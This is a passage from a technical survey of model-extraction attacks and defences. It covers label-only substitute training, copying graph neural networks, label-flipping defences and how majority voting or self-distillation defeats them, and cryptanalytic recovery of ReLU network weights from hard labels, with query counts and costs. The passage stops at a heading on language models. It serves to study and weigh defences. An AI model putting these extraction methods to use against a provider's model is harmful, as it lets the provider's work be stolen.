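The table gives the substitute's accuracy, with the number of queries in brackets. Pei and colleagues ran all three attacks themselves. DFTA is an earlier attack, also designed to save queries.

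| Attack | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | 80.2% (5,000) | 66.6% (30,000) | 43.9% (30,000) | 22.3% (200,000) |
| DFTA | 64.4% (20,000) | 57.4% (50,000) | 39.5% (50,000) | 20.1% (400,000) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 43.3% (500,000) | 39.8% (1 million) | 34.8% (1 million) | 15.9% (2 million) |

The new attack did better than DFTA with fewer queries on every victim. The comparison with Yuan and colleagues' attack is less informative, because that attack ran on a small fraction of its intended query budget and also aims for robustness. The comparison shows only that their method works badly with a million queries.

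The loss that pushes images apart contributed most to the copy's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that loss alone gave 40.8% accuracy, while the variance loss alone gave 23.1%. Adding the reused labels to the first loss raised accuracy to 41.9%, and using all three gave 43.8%.

Pei and colleagues also report a "consistency" score, which is lower than fidelity because it discounts chance agreement. With ten equally common classes, their consistency score of 39.5% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a fidelity of about 45.5%. On a digit classifier hosted by Microsoft Azure, their attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the accuracy that DFTA reached with 100,000.

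### What real pictures are worth

Few of these results are directly comparable across papers. The closest comparison is on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 labels, where *Black-Box Dissector* reached 80.5% with ImageNet photographs and Pei and colleagues reached 43.9% with generated images. Both attacked a ResNet-34, but each trained its own, and Pei and colleagues used a smaller substitute. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points, so most of it is probably due to the use of real pictures.

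An attacker can partly compensate with more queries. Sanyal and colleagues' copy, trained with drawn shapes, reached 84.5%, slightly above the *Black-Box Dissector* result, but they used more than 250 times as many queries and their victim was four points more accurate. Yuan and colleagues' 77.9% is not comparable because their victim was only 82.6% accurate.

Pretraining can also matter as much as the choice of attack. On Caltech-256 and birds, plain label-only training in the *ModelGuard* benchmark gave higher accuracy than the specialised method of *Black-Box Dissector*. But the *ModelGuard* attacker had 50,000 queries, more accurate victims and a substitute pretrained on ImageNet, so this does not show that plain training is the better attack. Oliynyk and colleagues found that a substitute trained from scratch does better against a victim that was also trained from scratch than against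 a pretrained one.

Real images from the wrong domain may not help an attacker much. Wang and Luan used general photographs and images of a different kind of tissue to attack a medical tissue classifier with 85.7% accuracy. Their copies reached 40.2% when trained on labels and 37.1% when trained on probabilities, both too poor for the difference to mean much.

### Copying graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies items by their features and their links to other items. For example, it might use a research paper's words and citations to assign it to a field. The network's encoder turns each item into a list of numbers, and a smaller part, the head, uses that list to assign a class.

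*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can obtain a usable encoder without querying the victim. If the victim has to classify items that were not in its training graph, the attacker can use an encoder with random weights. Such an encoder still combines an item's features with those of its neighbours, and the result often separates the classes well. If the victim works on one fixed graph, the attacker trains the encoder on that graph without labels, which takes little compute because such graphs are usually small.

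The attacker then uses all the queries to train the head. They group the encoder's outputs into as many clusters as they have queries, query the victim with the item nearest the centre of each cluster, and train the head on the returned labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 100 labels. The last two columns both use randomly chosen items, but the first uses the same random encoder and the second trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

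| Graph | Victim | Cluster selection | Random selection | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics co-authors | 96.0 | 91.2 | 86.0 | 89.9 |
| Photography products | 93.0 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| Reddit posts | 94.8 | 82.5 | 76.9 | 47.0 |
| Computer science co-authors | 93.9 | 78.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| Wikipedia articles | 72.5 | 65.5 | 63.0 | 61.6 |

Podhajski and colleagues emphasise the 91% on the physics graph and write that the best earlier attack needed about 5,000 queries and extra outputs to match it. Their own comparison weakens this claim, because an earlier attack with the extra outputs reached 90.6% with 100 queries, and ordinary training without them reached 89.9%. The Reddit result is better evidence for the method, because ordinary training failed there.

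Choosing the items with the substitute's least confident predictions worked very badly with so few labels. On the physics graph it gave 56.4%, far below random selection. A substitute trained on a handful of labels probably has unreliable confidence scores, whereas clustering needs no labels.

On fixed citation graphs, the attacker could make only ten queries. With one type of substitute, the attack reached 57.7% accuracy on Cora, 65.6% on Citeseer and 69.9% on Pubmed, compared with 83.3%, 72.1% and 80.0% for the victims. Ordinary training of the same substitute gave 39.1%, 37.8% and 57.1%. In all these experiments the attacker's data came from the same source as the victim's, which favours the attacker more than having to query a bird classifier with ImageNet photographs.

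*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve attacks on ten graphs with matched query budgets, and concluded that a graph network is easy to copy with a medium budget. For the main family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly up to about half the largest budget and then levelled off.

Three of the twelve attacks use generated graphs and differ in how they train the substitute. The first uses the victim's scores, the second uses only labels, and the third uses labels and also trains two substitutes to agree with each other. On a graph of computer products, their fidelity was 67.5%, 43.9% and 72.9% respectively with the smallest budget, and 73.7%, 28.4% and 66.7% with twice that budget. The results varied by up to 20 points between runs, so it is unclear whether the first or the third attack is better. This graph was unusually hard for the second attack. On most of the other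 graphs, the attacks that used generated graphs were competitive with those that used real data.

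## Defences that return wrong labels

A provider that distorts or withholds the scores still reveals the labels, and attackers can train a good copy from those. The remaining option is to make some of the labels wrong. A defender can draw a new random error for each query, so that the same photograph is labelled "cat" one time and "dog" the next. They can also fix the errors in advance, so that a given photograph always gets the same label. Or they can return wrong labels only for inputs that seem to come from an attacker. Each method requires a different response from the attacker and harms different customers.

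### Fresh errors on every query

Suppose a two-class model flips each answer with probability 10%, independently of all its other answers. An attacker can send the same picture five times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are, which has probability

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Five repeats therefore cut the error rate from 10% to 0.86%, and nine cut it to 0.09%. An honest customer can do the same, but has to pay for five queries to get one answer.

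Majority voting takes many more repeated queries as the flip rate approaches one half. If the defence flips 40% of labels, a majority vote over five repeats is still wrong 32% of the time, and the attacker needs roughly 130 repeats to bring that below 1%.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-class models. Let ρ be the highest probability of a wrong label on any input, and suppose an active-learning attack needs q correct labels to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. If ρ is below one half, an attacker can succeed against the defended model with probability at least 1 − 2δ by using

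8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries. The attacker runs the original attack but sends each query r times and keeps the most frequent label. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent random outcomes is likely to stray from its average, shows that each vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/8). Setting r to 8 ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)² lowers this to δ/q. The chance that any of the q votes is wrong is then at most δ, and the original attack's own chance of failure adds another δ.

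The bound overestimates how many times an attacker must repeat each query. For an attack with 900 queries, a 1% chance of failure and a 10% flip rate, it gives 143 repeats per query, while an exact calculation shows that 19 are enough.

Flipping labels at a constant rate cannot protect a two-class model. If the rate is below one half, the attacker can remove the errors by majority vote. At one half or above, the service is useless because customers get the wrong answer at least as often as the right one.

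Chandrasekaran and colleagues also measured the cost of extracting a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 input features. Without a defence, an active-learning attack recovered the classifier's weights almost exactly with 900 queries, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. When the model flipped 40% of its labels, the attack took 36,546 queries, which would cost $3.65. The attack on the defended model used an algorithm that tolerates noise directly, which takes fewer queries than repeating each one, but the attacker had to know the flip rate in advance.

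With more than two classes, voting can work even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class model gives a wrong label 60% of the time and spreads the errors evenly, the right label appears in 40% of the answers and each wrong one in less than 7%. A defender can prevent this by choosing the same wrong class every time it gives a wrong label for a particular input. Voting then works only if fewer than half of the answers are wrong.

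### Fresh errors near the border

The theorem requires the error rate to stay below one half on every input. A defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, designed for linear classifiers, avoids this condition by adding noise where active learners send their queries. The defender learns a distribution of accurate classifiers and draws a new one to answer each query. The classifiers agree on inputs far from the border between the classes, so most honest customers notice nothing. They disagree close to the border, where the returned label is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

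Active learners send most of their queries close to the decision boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured an average error rate of about one half on the queries chosen by their own attack. The attacker could not tell which inputs had error rates slightly above one half and which had rates slightly below, so voting could not recover the correct labels, and their active-learning attacks failed.

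A much cruder attack succeeded. The attacker draws m random points xᵢ from the surface of a sphere, asks for their labels yᵢ (+1 or −1), and computes

v = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The direction of v is the estimate of the victim's weight vector. The terms yᵢxᵢ point towards the true weight vector more often than away from it, because the labels are right more often than wrong. They cancel out on average in all other directions.

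An attacker who gives up choosing the queries needs far more of them for a precise estimate. The number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors, both scaled to length 1. An error of 0.1 took at most about 10,000 queries and an error of 0.001 about ten million, or $1 and $1,000 at the same prices. Without the defence, 900 queries were enough for an error of 0.0001. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still consider input-dependent noise the most promising kind of defence, although they suspect that preventing extraction may require some loss of accuracy.

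The boundary differential privacy layer of Zheng and colleagues also perturbs a two-class model's outputs for inputs near the decision boundary, so that an attacker cannot tell those inputs apart. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, Yan and colleagues broke this defence by flooding it with queries and then proposed a version that also monitors the queries. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports an extraction rate of close to 90% against the original layer for an attacker with many queries.

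### Errors fixed for each input

A defender can defeat voting over repeated queries by deriving each error from the input, for example by seeding the random number generator with the image. An attacker who sends the same mislabelled cat picture five times then gets "dog" five times.

The attacker can still learn from other pictures of cats. If the defender has labelled a random 10% of them as dogs, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the substitute assigns them a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Its top class is still cat, even for the picture that the victim labels as a dog. The attacker is again taking a majority vote, but over similar inputs instead of repeats of one input.

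If each label is flipped with probability ρ, the number of labels needed to keep the signal equally clear grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². With the two classes written as +1 and −1, a noisy label is on average 1 − 2ρ times the true label, so the signal shrinks by that factor. The random variation in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so n has to grow with the square of 1/(1 − 2ρ) to compensate.

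The same factor appears in a result that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite for linear classifiers with d features. If each label is wrong with probability at most ρ, an attacker needs on the order of

d/(1 − 2ρ)² · log(1/ε)

labels, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The learning algorithm takes a stream of new inputs and does not depend on repeating any of them. Compared with clean labels, the factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, about 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

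This averaging works only if the errors on similar inputs are unrelated. If the defender labels every photograph of a tabby cat "dog", the substitute learns to label tabby cats as dogs, and honest customers who submit such photographs also get the wrong label. Large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them, especially when they have few labels to learn from.

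### Random flips on graph networks

Podhajski and colleagues tested random label flips as a defence against their attack on graph neural networks. In this attack, the attacker uses an encoder with random weights and trains only the small head on the victim's labels. The defender changed each predicted class with probability 10%, so about ten of the attacker's 100 labels were wrong. The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent for this attack and for ordinary training of the whole network.

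| Graph | Their attack, clean labels | Their attack, 10% flips | Ordinary training, clean labels | Ordinary training, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics co-authors | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.0 |
| Photography products | 86.8 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 68.1 |
| Reddit posts | 82.5 | 79.1 | 47.0 | 28.6 |
| Computer science co-authors | 78.4 | 77.9 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Wikipedia articles | 65.5 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 60.8 |

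Their attack lost between 0.5 and 4.3 points. Ordinary training lost 13 points on the photography graph and 18 on Reddit, probably because a whole network can memorise wrong labels more easily than a small head can.

Podhajski and colleagues acknowledge that flipping labels also makes the victim less accurate. Flipping one label in ten would lower the accuracy of these victims by about 7 to 9.5 points, more than the attack lost on any of the five graphs. On the physics graph, the victim's accuracy would fall from 96.0% to about 86.5%, below the 90.0% accuracy of the attacker's copy.

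Wrong labels do more damage when the attacker has very few labels. On the Pubmed citation graph, where the attacker could make only ten queries, the same flips lowered the accuracy of one type of substitute from 67.0% to 57.2%. With ten labels, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong, and there are few correct ones to offset it. The results varied by six or seven points between runs, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

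### Errors aimed at suspicious inputs

Flipping labels at random gives wrong labels to honest customers as often as to attackers. Adaptive Misinformation tries to avoid this by answering from a second network, trained to be wrong, whenever the victim model's confidence falls below a threshold. Repeating a query does not help the attacker, because the same input always gets the same answer.

Kariyappa and Qureshi consider that an attacker might get around their defence by keeping only the answers with high reported confidence, which probably come from the real model. They reply that the defender can adjust the confidence of either network until the two look alike, and that the attacker would have to throw away most of the answers anyway. If the provider returns only labels, the attacker has no confidence scores to filter by.

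*Black-Box Dissector* tested Adaptive Misinformation and Prediction Poisoning against attackers who used 30,000 labels to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Prediction Poisoning shifts probability towards the class that most misdirects the attacker's training, and this version can change the label. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The column headings give the confidence threshold for Adaptive Misinformation and the perturbation size for Prediction Poisoning, and higher values of either mean a stronger defence.

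| | No defence | Misinformation, 0.7 | Misinformation, 0.9 | Poisoning, 0.5 | Poisoning, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 89.5 |
| Knockoff Nets | 74.4 | 73.6 | 55.0 | 71.8 | 58.0 |
| ActiveThief, entropy | 74.2 | 64.8 | 51.1 | 72.1 | 65.8 |
| ActiveThief, k-center | 74.2 | 59.8 | 50.2 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| *Black-Box Dissector* | 80.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
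| The same without self-distillation | 79.0 | 73.6 | 61.8 | 78.9 | 76.5 |

Both defences seriously weakened the older attacks. At the strongest setting of Adaptive Misinformation, the Knockoff Nets substitute lost 19 points and the victim lost six. The *Black-Box Dissector* substitute also lost six points at that setting, but only about one at the strongest setting of Prediction Poisoning.

At the 0.7 threshold, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the score of Knockoff Nets, which sent random pictures, by less than a point, but lowered the scores of the two versions of ActiveThief by 9 and 14 points. ActiveThief selects pictures that its copy of the model is uncertain about or that differ from earlier ones. The victim model probably has low confidence on many of these too, so more of the answers come from the network that gives wrong labels. Noise near the decision boundary of a linear classifier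 caused the same problem for active learners. An attacker who suspects this kind of defence may do better to choose pictures at random.

CIFAR-10 is a fairly easy task, and these attackers had many labels for each of its ten classes. On the harder bird classification task in the *ModelGuard* benchmark, Adaptive Misinformation nearly halved the accuracy of a substitute model trained only on labels.

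### Why self-distillation helps

Self-distillation means training a model on its own predictions. In *Black-Box Dissector*, these predictions are the averaged soft labels for extra images that the attacker never sends to the victim.

This added only 1.5 points without a defence, but 12.6 points against the strongest Adaptive Misinformation defence. Against that defence, the attack without it did only seven points better than Knockoff Nets. *Black-Box Dissector* attributes the difference to overfitting. The defences put wrong labels into the training set, and a network that fits every label closely learns the wrong ones too.

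Self-distillation makes this kind of defence harder in two ways. The extra pictures never pass through the defence, so their labels contain its errors only to the extent that the previous substitute has learned them. That substitute was also trained on thousands of labels, so one mislabelled cat has little effect on its predictions for other cats. This is the same averaging over similar inputs, but it requires no extra queries.

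The method *Black-Box Dissector* uses to prevent overfitting cannot correct an error that the substitute has learned as a general rule. Other methods, such as stronger weight decay, might work as well, but the paper did not test them against wrong labels.

### Relaxing the guarantee of ADS-C

ADS-C normally limits its perturbation for each input so that the top class never changes, which means it has no effect on an attacker who uses only labels. Ullah and Khojasteh also tested versions that weaken this guarantee. In one, the limit applies to each input with probability q, and the remaining inputs get the full perturbation, which often changes their label. A fixed random seed determines which inputs these are, so repeated queries always get the same answer.

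The table compares the original ADS-C with a version in which q is 0.9, both at a requested strength of 3. All figures except those in the last column are the substitute's accuracy in per cent.

| | Trained on scores | Trained on labels | Victim's loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, original | 30.0 | 47.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, q = 0.9 | 25.9 | 38.5 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 51.8 | 81.6 | 0 |
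| CIFAR-10, q = 0.9 | 45.8 | 73.1 | 7.9 |

The attacker still does better using only labels, by 12.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 27.3 on CIFAR-10. But the wrong labels make the label-only substitute about 8.5 points worse on each dataset.

At most about one label in ten was wrong in Ullah and Khojasteh's experiment, yet the attacker lost more than in Podhajski and colleagues' experiment with 100 labels and 10% of them flipped. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to systematic errors. The perturbation pushes each input towards a class that should harm the student, and the student learns this pattern instead of averaging it out. The two experiments used very different models and numbers of labels, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from the choice of wrong class.

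Ullah and Khojasteh measure the trade-off as the number of points the substitute loses for each point the victim loses. They treat a rate of 1 as break-even, because a defence at that rate is no better than deploying a worse model. The table shows the rate when the attacker uses either scores or labels, whichever works better for the attack.

| Share of inputs that keep the limit | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
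|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| 70% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The defender therefore loses about one point of accuracy for each point the attacker loses. The trade looks much better for the defender if the attacker keeps using the scores. Reducing that attacker's copy to 25.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the unlimited perturbation would lower the victim's accuracy by 32.8 points, five times as much as with the q = 0.9 version.

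Another variant applies a small minimum perturbation to every input, which changes the label only when the top two classes are almost tied. With a minimum strength of 0.05, the victim's accuracy fell by 0.30 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10. The loss is small partly because the victim already misclassifies many of these inputs, and changing the label sometimes corrects it. Among the misclassified inputs whose label changed, the true class had been the victim's second choice 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100.

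These errors gave no protection against label-only training. On CIFAR-100, the substitute reached 46.7% and 47.3% at two minimum strengths, compared with 47.0% under the original ADS-C. The attacker sent the whole training set, so at most a few labels in a thousand were wrong. The variant's only benefit is that an attacker can no longer be certain which answers the defence has left unchanged.

### What honest customers pay

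Falsified labels can push a label-only attacker's accuracy below the hard-label baseline, which a label-preserving defence cannot do. How much accuracy the attacker loses relative to the victim depends heavily on the attack. At their strongest settings on CIFAR-10, Adaptive Misinformation and Prediction Poisoning reduced the accuracy of Knockoff Nets by about three and eight points respectively for each point the victim lost. Against *Black-Box Dissector*, the reductions were only 0.9 and 0.6 points. A provider that tests its defence against an older attack can therefore greatly overestimate how much protection it gets for the accuracy its customers lose.

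The provider must also sacrifice more accuracy to stop extraction if the scores it returns still reveal the right answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the strength of Prediction Poisoning until the victim's accuracy fell to 0%, yet substitutes trained with Knockoff Nets to copy the digit and flower classifiers were still close to 50% accurate. The returned score vectors had the wrong top class but remained closely related to the unperturbed ones.

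Counting one point of the victim's accuracy as equal to one point of the substitute's is only a convention. A provider may accept losing more accuracy for each point the substitute loses if a rival's copy would ruin its business, while a hospital's supplier may accept no deliberate errors at all. If the provider falsifies labels only for flagged accounts, as *Caliber* proposes, the harm to honest customers depends on how many of them it flags by mistake.

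Average accuracy also does not show which customers get the wrong answers. Random flips spread the errors evenly, while Adaptive Misinformation concentrates them on customers with unusual or unclear inputs, such as a doctor with a poor scan, who may most need a reliable answer. The errors are fixed for each input, so sending the same scan again gives the same wrong answer.

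## Recovering a network's weights from labels

An attacker who wants a functionally equivalent copy, one that agrees with the victim on every input, has to recover the weights. Cryptographers took up this problem because it resembles recovering a cipher's secret key by choosing the messages it encrypts. Their first attacks needed the network's exact outputs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that four papers presenting such attacks all described label-only output as a defence.

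### What exact outputs reveal

These attacks target ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs. If the result is positive, the neuron is on and outputs it; otherwise the neuron is off and outputs zero. The network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. The input space therefore divides into cells, each with a different linear function, and crossing the boundary between two cells switches a neuron on or off.

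Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, which answers "A" when

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1

is positive and "B" otherwise. It has four cells.

| | x₁ < 0 | x₁ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ > 0 | f = x₂ − 1 | f = x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| x₂ < 0 | f = −1 | f = x₁ − 1 |

An attacker who sees the value of f can hold x₂ at 0.5 and raise x₁ from −1 to 1. The output stays at −0.5 until x₁ reaches 0 and then climbs, so the first neuron's wall must pass through (0, 0.5). Enough such points determine the wall, and the wall determines the neuron's weights up to a scale factor.

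With labels alone, the same walk shows no change at x₁ = 0. The label stays "B" until x₁ passes 0.5, where it changes even though no neuron switches. This is why the earlier researchers expected that revealing only labels would be safe.

### What the decision boundary reveals

A label-only attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the top two classes tie. They take two inputs with different labels, query the midpoint, keep the half whose endpoints have different labels, and repeat. Forty queries shrink the distance between the inputs by a factor of about a trillion.

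For a linear classifier, the boundary gives away almost everything. Suppose the victim answers 1 when 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 is positive and 0 otherwise. Following the method of Chen and colleagues, the attacker proceeds like this:

1. Bisecting between (0, 0) and (3, 3), which have different labels, leads to the boundary point (1, 1).
2. A step to (2, 1) gives the answer 1, so the first weight is positive.
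3. With x₁ held at 2, a second search along x₂ finds the boundary at (2, 0.5). Raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 0.5 cancelled out, so the second weight is twice the first.
4. The attacker sets the weights to 1 and 2. The boundary passes through (1, 1), so the constant must be −3.

The copy, x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, is half the victim's function, 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6. An attacker can't recover the missing factor of two from any number of labels, because every positive multiple of a function gives the same label at every point. The two models can still differ in confidence. At (2, 1), the sigmoid function turns the victim's score of 2 into a probability of 0.88 and the copy's score of 1 into 0.73.

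In a ReLU network, the boundary is flat inside each cell and can bend only at a wall. In the two-neuron example, it runs along x₂ = 1 while x₁ is negative, slopes down from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and then runs along x₁ = 1. Each bend lies on one neuron's wall, so an attacker who follows the boundary using only labels finds points where neurons switch on or off.

### The first label-only attack

Chen and colleagues treat the network around each boundary point as a linear classifier and recover it as above. To isolate one neuron's weights, they need a boundary point where it is the only active neuron in its layer and every neuron in the previous layer is active. The later layers then only multiply that neuron's output by one constant and add another.

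The attacker cannot see which neurons are active at a given point, so they try combinations of points, build a candidate network from each combination, and discard the candidates that contradict the data. For n neurons in k hidden layers, the work grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k). This is about 8 million steps for four neurons in one layer and about 10³⁴ steps for ten.

The table gives results at the finest search precision tested. The trained networks each separated two digits or two CIFAR-10 classes.

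| Victim | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Queries | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 25,120 inputs | 4 | 100,489 | 107 million | 0.0000001 |
| Random weights, 1,024 inputs | 2 + 2 | 2,059 | 5.9 million | 0.0000007 |
| Trained on digits | 2 | 1,573 | 1.3 million | up to 0.00013 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 2 | 6,149 | about 5 million | up to 0.00012 |

The victim networks are smaller than their parameter counts suggest, since nearly all the weights connect the inputs to a few neurons. At one to two dollars per thousand queries, copying a two-neuron digit classifier would cost $1,300 to $2,600. The attack also handles only two classes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the activation pattern it needs may never occur for some neurons.

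### An attack in polynomial time

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removes the search over combinations by using bends in the boundary. The attacker finds two nearby boundary points and follows the straight line through them until it leaves the boundary, which shows that the boundary has bent. They then measure the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend, with one binary search per input coordinate.

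With three inputs, the boundary consists of flat patches, and two neighbouring patches meet along a line that lies in some neuron's wall. Determining the wall takes a second line, from another bend of the same neuron, because the wall could be rotated about a single line. With 3,072 inputs, each bend gives a 3,070-dimensional piece of a 3,071-dimensional wall.

The attacker can use the same geometry to tell which bends come from the same neuron. Two pieces from one first-layer neuron fit into a single wall, while pieces from different neurons together span the whole space. A deeper neuron's wall is bent in the input space but flat in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can pass the bends through it and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

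A wall does not show which side its neuron is active on. For example, max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁) have the same wall. Trying every combination of sides for a layer of 256 neurons would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Carlini and colleagues replaced this search with a statistical test. On the active side, the neuron adds its own changes to those of the rest of its layer, so neurons in later layers tend to change faster and switch sooner. The attacker measures the distance from a bend to the next switch of a later neuron in both directions, and counts a vote for the side with the shorter distance as the active one. If 65% of the votes are for one side, about 100 votes give 99% confidence. If only 55% are, the attacker needs about 1,000.

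The last layer has no ReLU, so once the attacker has recovered the hidden layers, what remains is a linear classifier with known inputs. Each point on the border between cat and dog gives one equation for the difference between the two classes' weights. Labels determine at most such differences between classes, up to a common positive factor. Ito and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that adding the same function to every logit changes no label.

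Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered every sign and usually recovered the weights to 18 or more bits of precision. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours more.

However, the researchers tested the steps separately and did not extract a network through a label interface. They computed the boundary's directions from the victim's weights instead of finding them through queries, and assumed at each layer that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They also did not count the time needed to group the bends, which they say would take weeks if done naively.

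The queries they avoided would have been expensive. Measuring both directions at one bend takes about 250,000 queries, at forty queries per search. Some of the deeper neurons rarely switch, and finding all their weights could require millions of bends. A million bends would take about 250 billion queries, which would cost $250 million at a dollar per thousand queries.

### Neurons that almost never switch off

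The polynomial bound assumes that an attacker can find enough bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested that assumption on 20-layer networks trained to classify digits and clothing. They recorded how often each neuron was active on random inputs. For the neuron in each layer that most rarely left its usual state, the chance of seeing it switch fell exponentially with depth. Neurons produced bends in proportion to how often they switched.

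An attacker can safely leave out a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always active feeds every neuron in the next layer, and an attacker who leaves it out gets those neurons' weights wrong. Ito and colleagues omitted one such neuron from the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The error fell at first as they collected more bends, then levelled off.

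Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the bends of the next layer instead. Let z be the outputs of the previous layer and h those of the ordinary neurons in the current one. An always-active neuron with weights w and constant b simply outputs w·z + b. A neuron in the next layer then switches where

u·h + c(w·z + b) + b′ = 0

Here u and c are that neuron's weights and b′ is its constant. The left-hand side is linear in h and z together, so the attacker can read both u and the product cw from the wall, which gives the hidden neuron's weights up to a factor. If several neurons are always active, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights, but these are enough to build the copy, which contains them as linear units with no ReLU.

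Ito and colleagues tried this on digit classifiers whose fourth layer had 1, 2 or 13 always-active neurons. The angle between the space spanned by the recovered weights and the true one was about 10⁻⁸. The copy can be wrong only on inputs where at least one of these neurons leaves its assumed state. If there are ten such neurons and each leaves that state on at most one input in a million, the copy is wrong on at most ten inputs in a million.

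Whether extraction takes polynomial time therefore depends partly on what counts as success. Recovering every weight can take exponentially many queries with this way of finding bends, and is impossible for a neuron that never switches. But the copy can match the original's labels without that neuron's exact weights, so an attacker who accepts a tiny error rate can work around it. The exponential growth was observed in experiments with random inputs, and an attacker who chose inputs more cleverly might see some neurons switch sooner.

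### The first complete attacks on trained networks

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues carried out all the steps of weight recovery using only labels, on trained networks with several hidden layers. Carlini and colleagues had already added a complete demonstration, but on an artificial, untrained network.

The main advance was a way to find the active side without further queries. In the two-neuron example, the boundary is perpendicular to (0, 1) where the first neuron is inactive and to (1, 1) where it is active. The cosine of the angle between this perpendicular direction and the neuron's weights, (1, 0), is 0 on the inactive side and 0.71 on the active side. The cosine varies more from bend to bend on the active side, because the neuron helps to set the boundary's direction there. Comparing the variation on the two sides reveals the sign. With corrections for distortion by earlier layers,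 this method recovered 506 of 510 signs in a digit classifier with 128-neuron layers, using 50 bends per neuron.

The complete attack targeted smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Since these inputs were not pictures of digits or clothes, the figure does not measure how well the copies would agree on the inputs customers send.

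Grouping the bends was another bottleneck. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow comparison with faster tests and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. It also extends label-only extraction to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

### Precision, noise and deployed models

The largest network in these label-only experiments had under a million parameters and classified 52% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while Carlini and colleagues cite 99.5% for a modern image model of a different design. The attacker also must know the victim's architecture. Physical access to the chip helps. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) combined labels with electromagnetic measurements of the chip to copy a 1.7-million-parameter network at 93.2% fidelity and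 a shortened MobileNet at 88.4%.

Chen et al. and Carlini et al. both assume that the victim computes with 64-bit numbers and accepts any real numbers as input. Chen et al. tested the effect of search precision on a network with four hidden neurons. Locating the boundary to within 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻¹² cut the largest parameter error from 0.0007 to 0.000005 and took 14% more queries. This test did not vary the precision of the victim's arithmetic.

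An interface that accepts only ordinary image files would restrict the attacker far more, because pixel values have only 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change is about 0.004, four billion times coarser than 10⁻¹². Neither paper tests such an interface or a victim that computes at low precision. Ito and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unknown whether the attacks would work under realistic noise, because small numerical errors build up from layer to layer.

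A label-preserving perturbation does not move the decision boundary, so it would not affect any of these attacks. Random label errors near the boundary are a more serious obstacle, since a single wrong answer can send a binary search into the wrong half. Repeating a query and taking the majority label helps only if the errors are drawn independently each time.

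## Language models that return only text

A language model is also a kind of classifier. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Many interfaces show only the tokens the model picked. To copy the model, an attacker collects prompts and answers and trains a substitute to predict the same tokens, using the same cross-entropy loss as for images.

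### Tokens as labels

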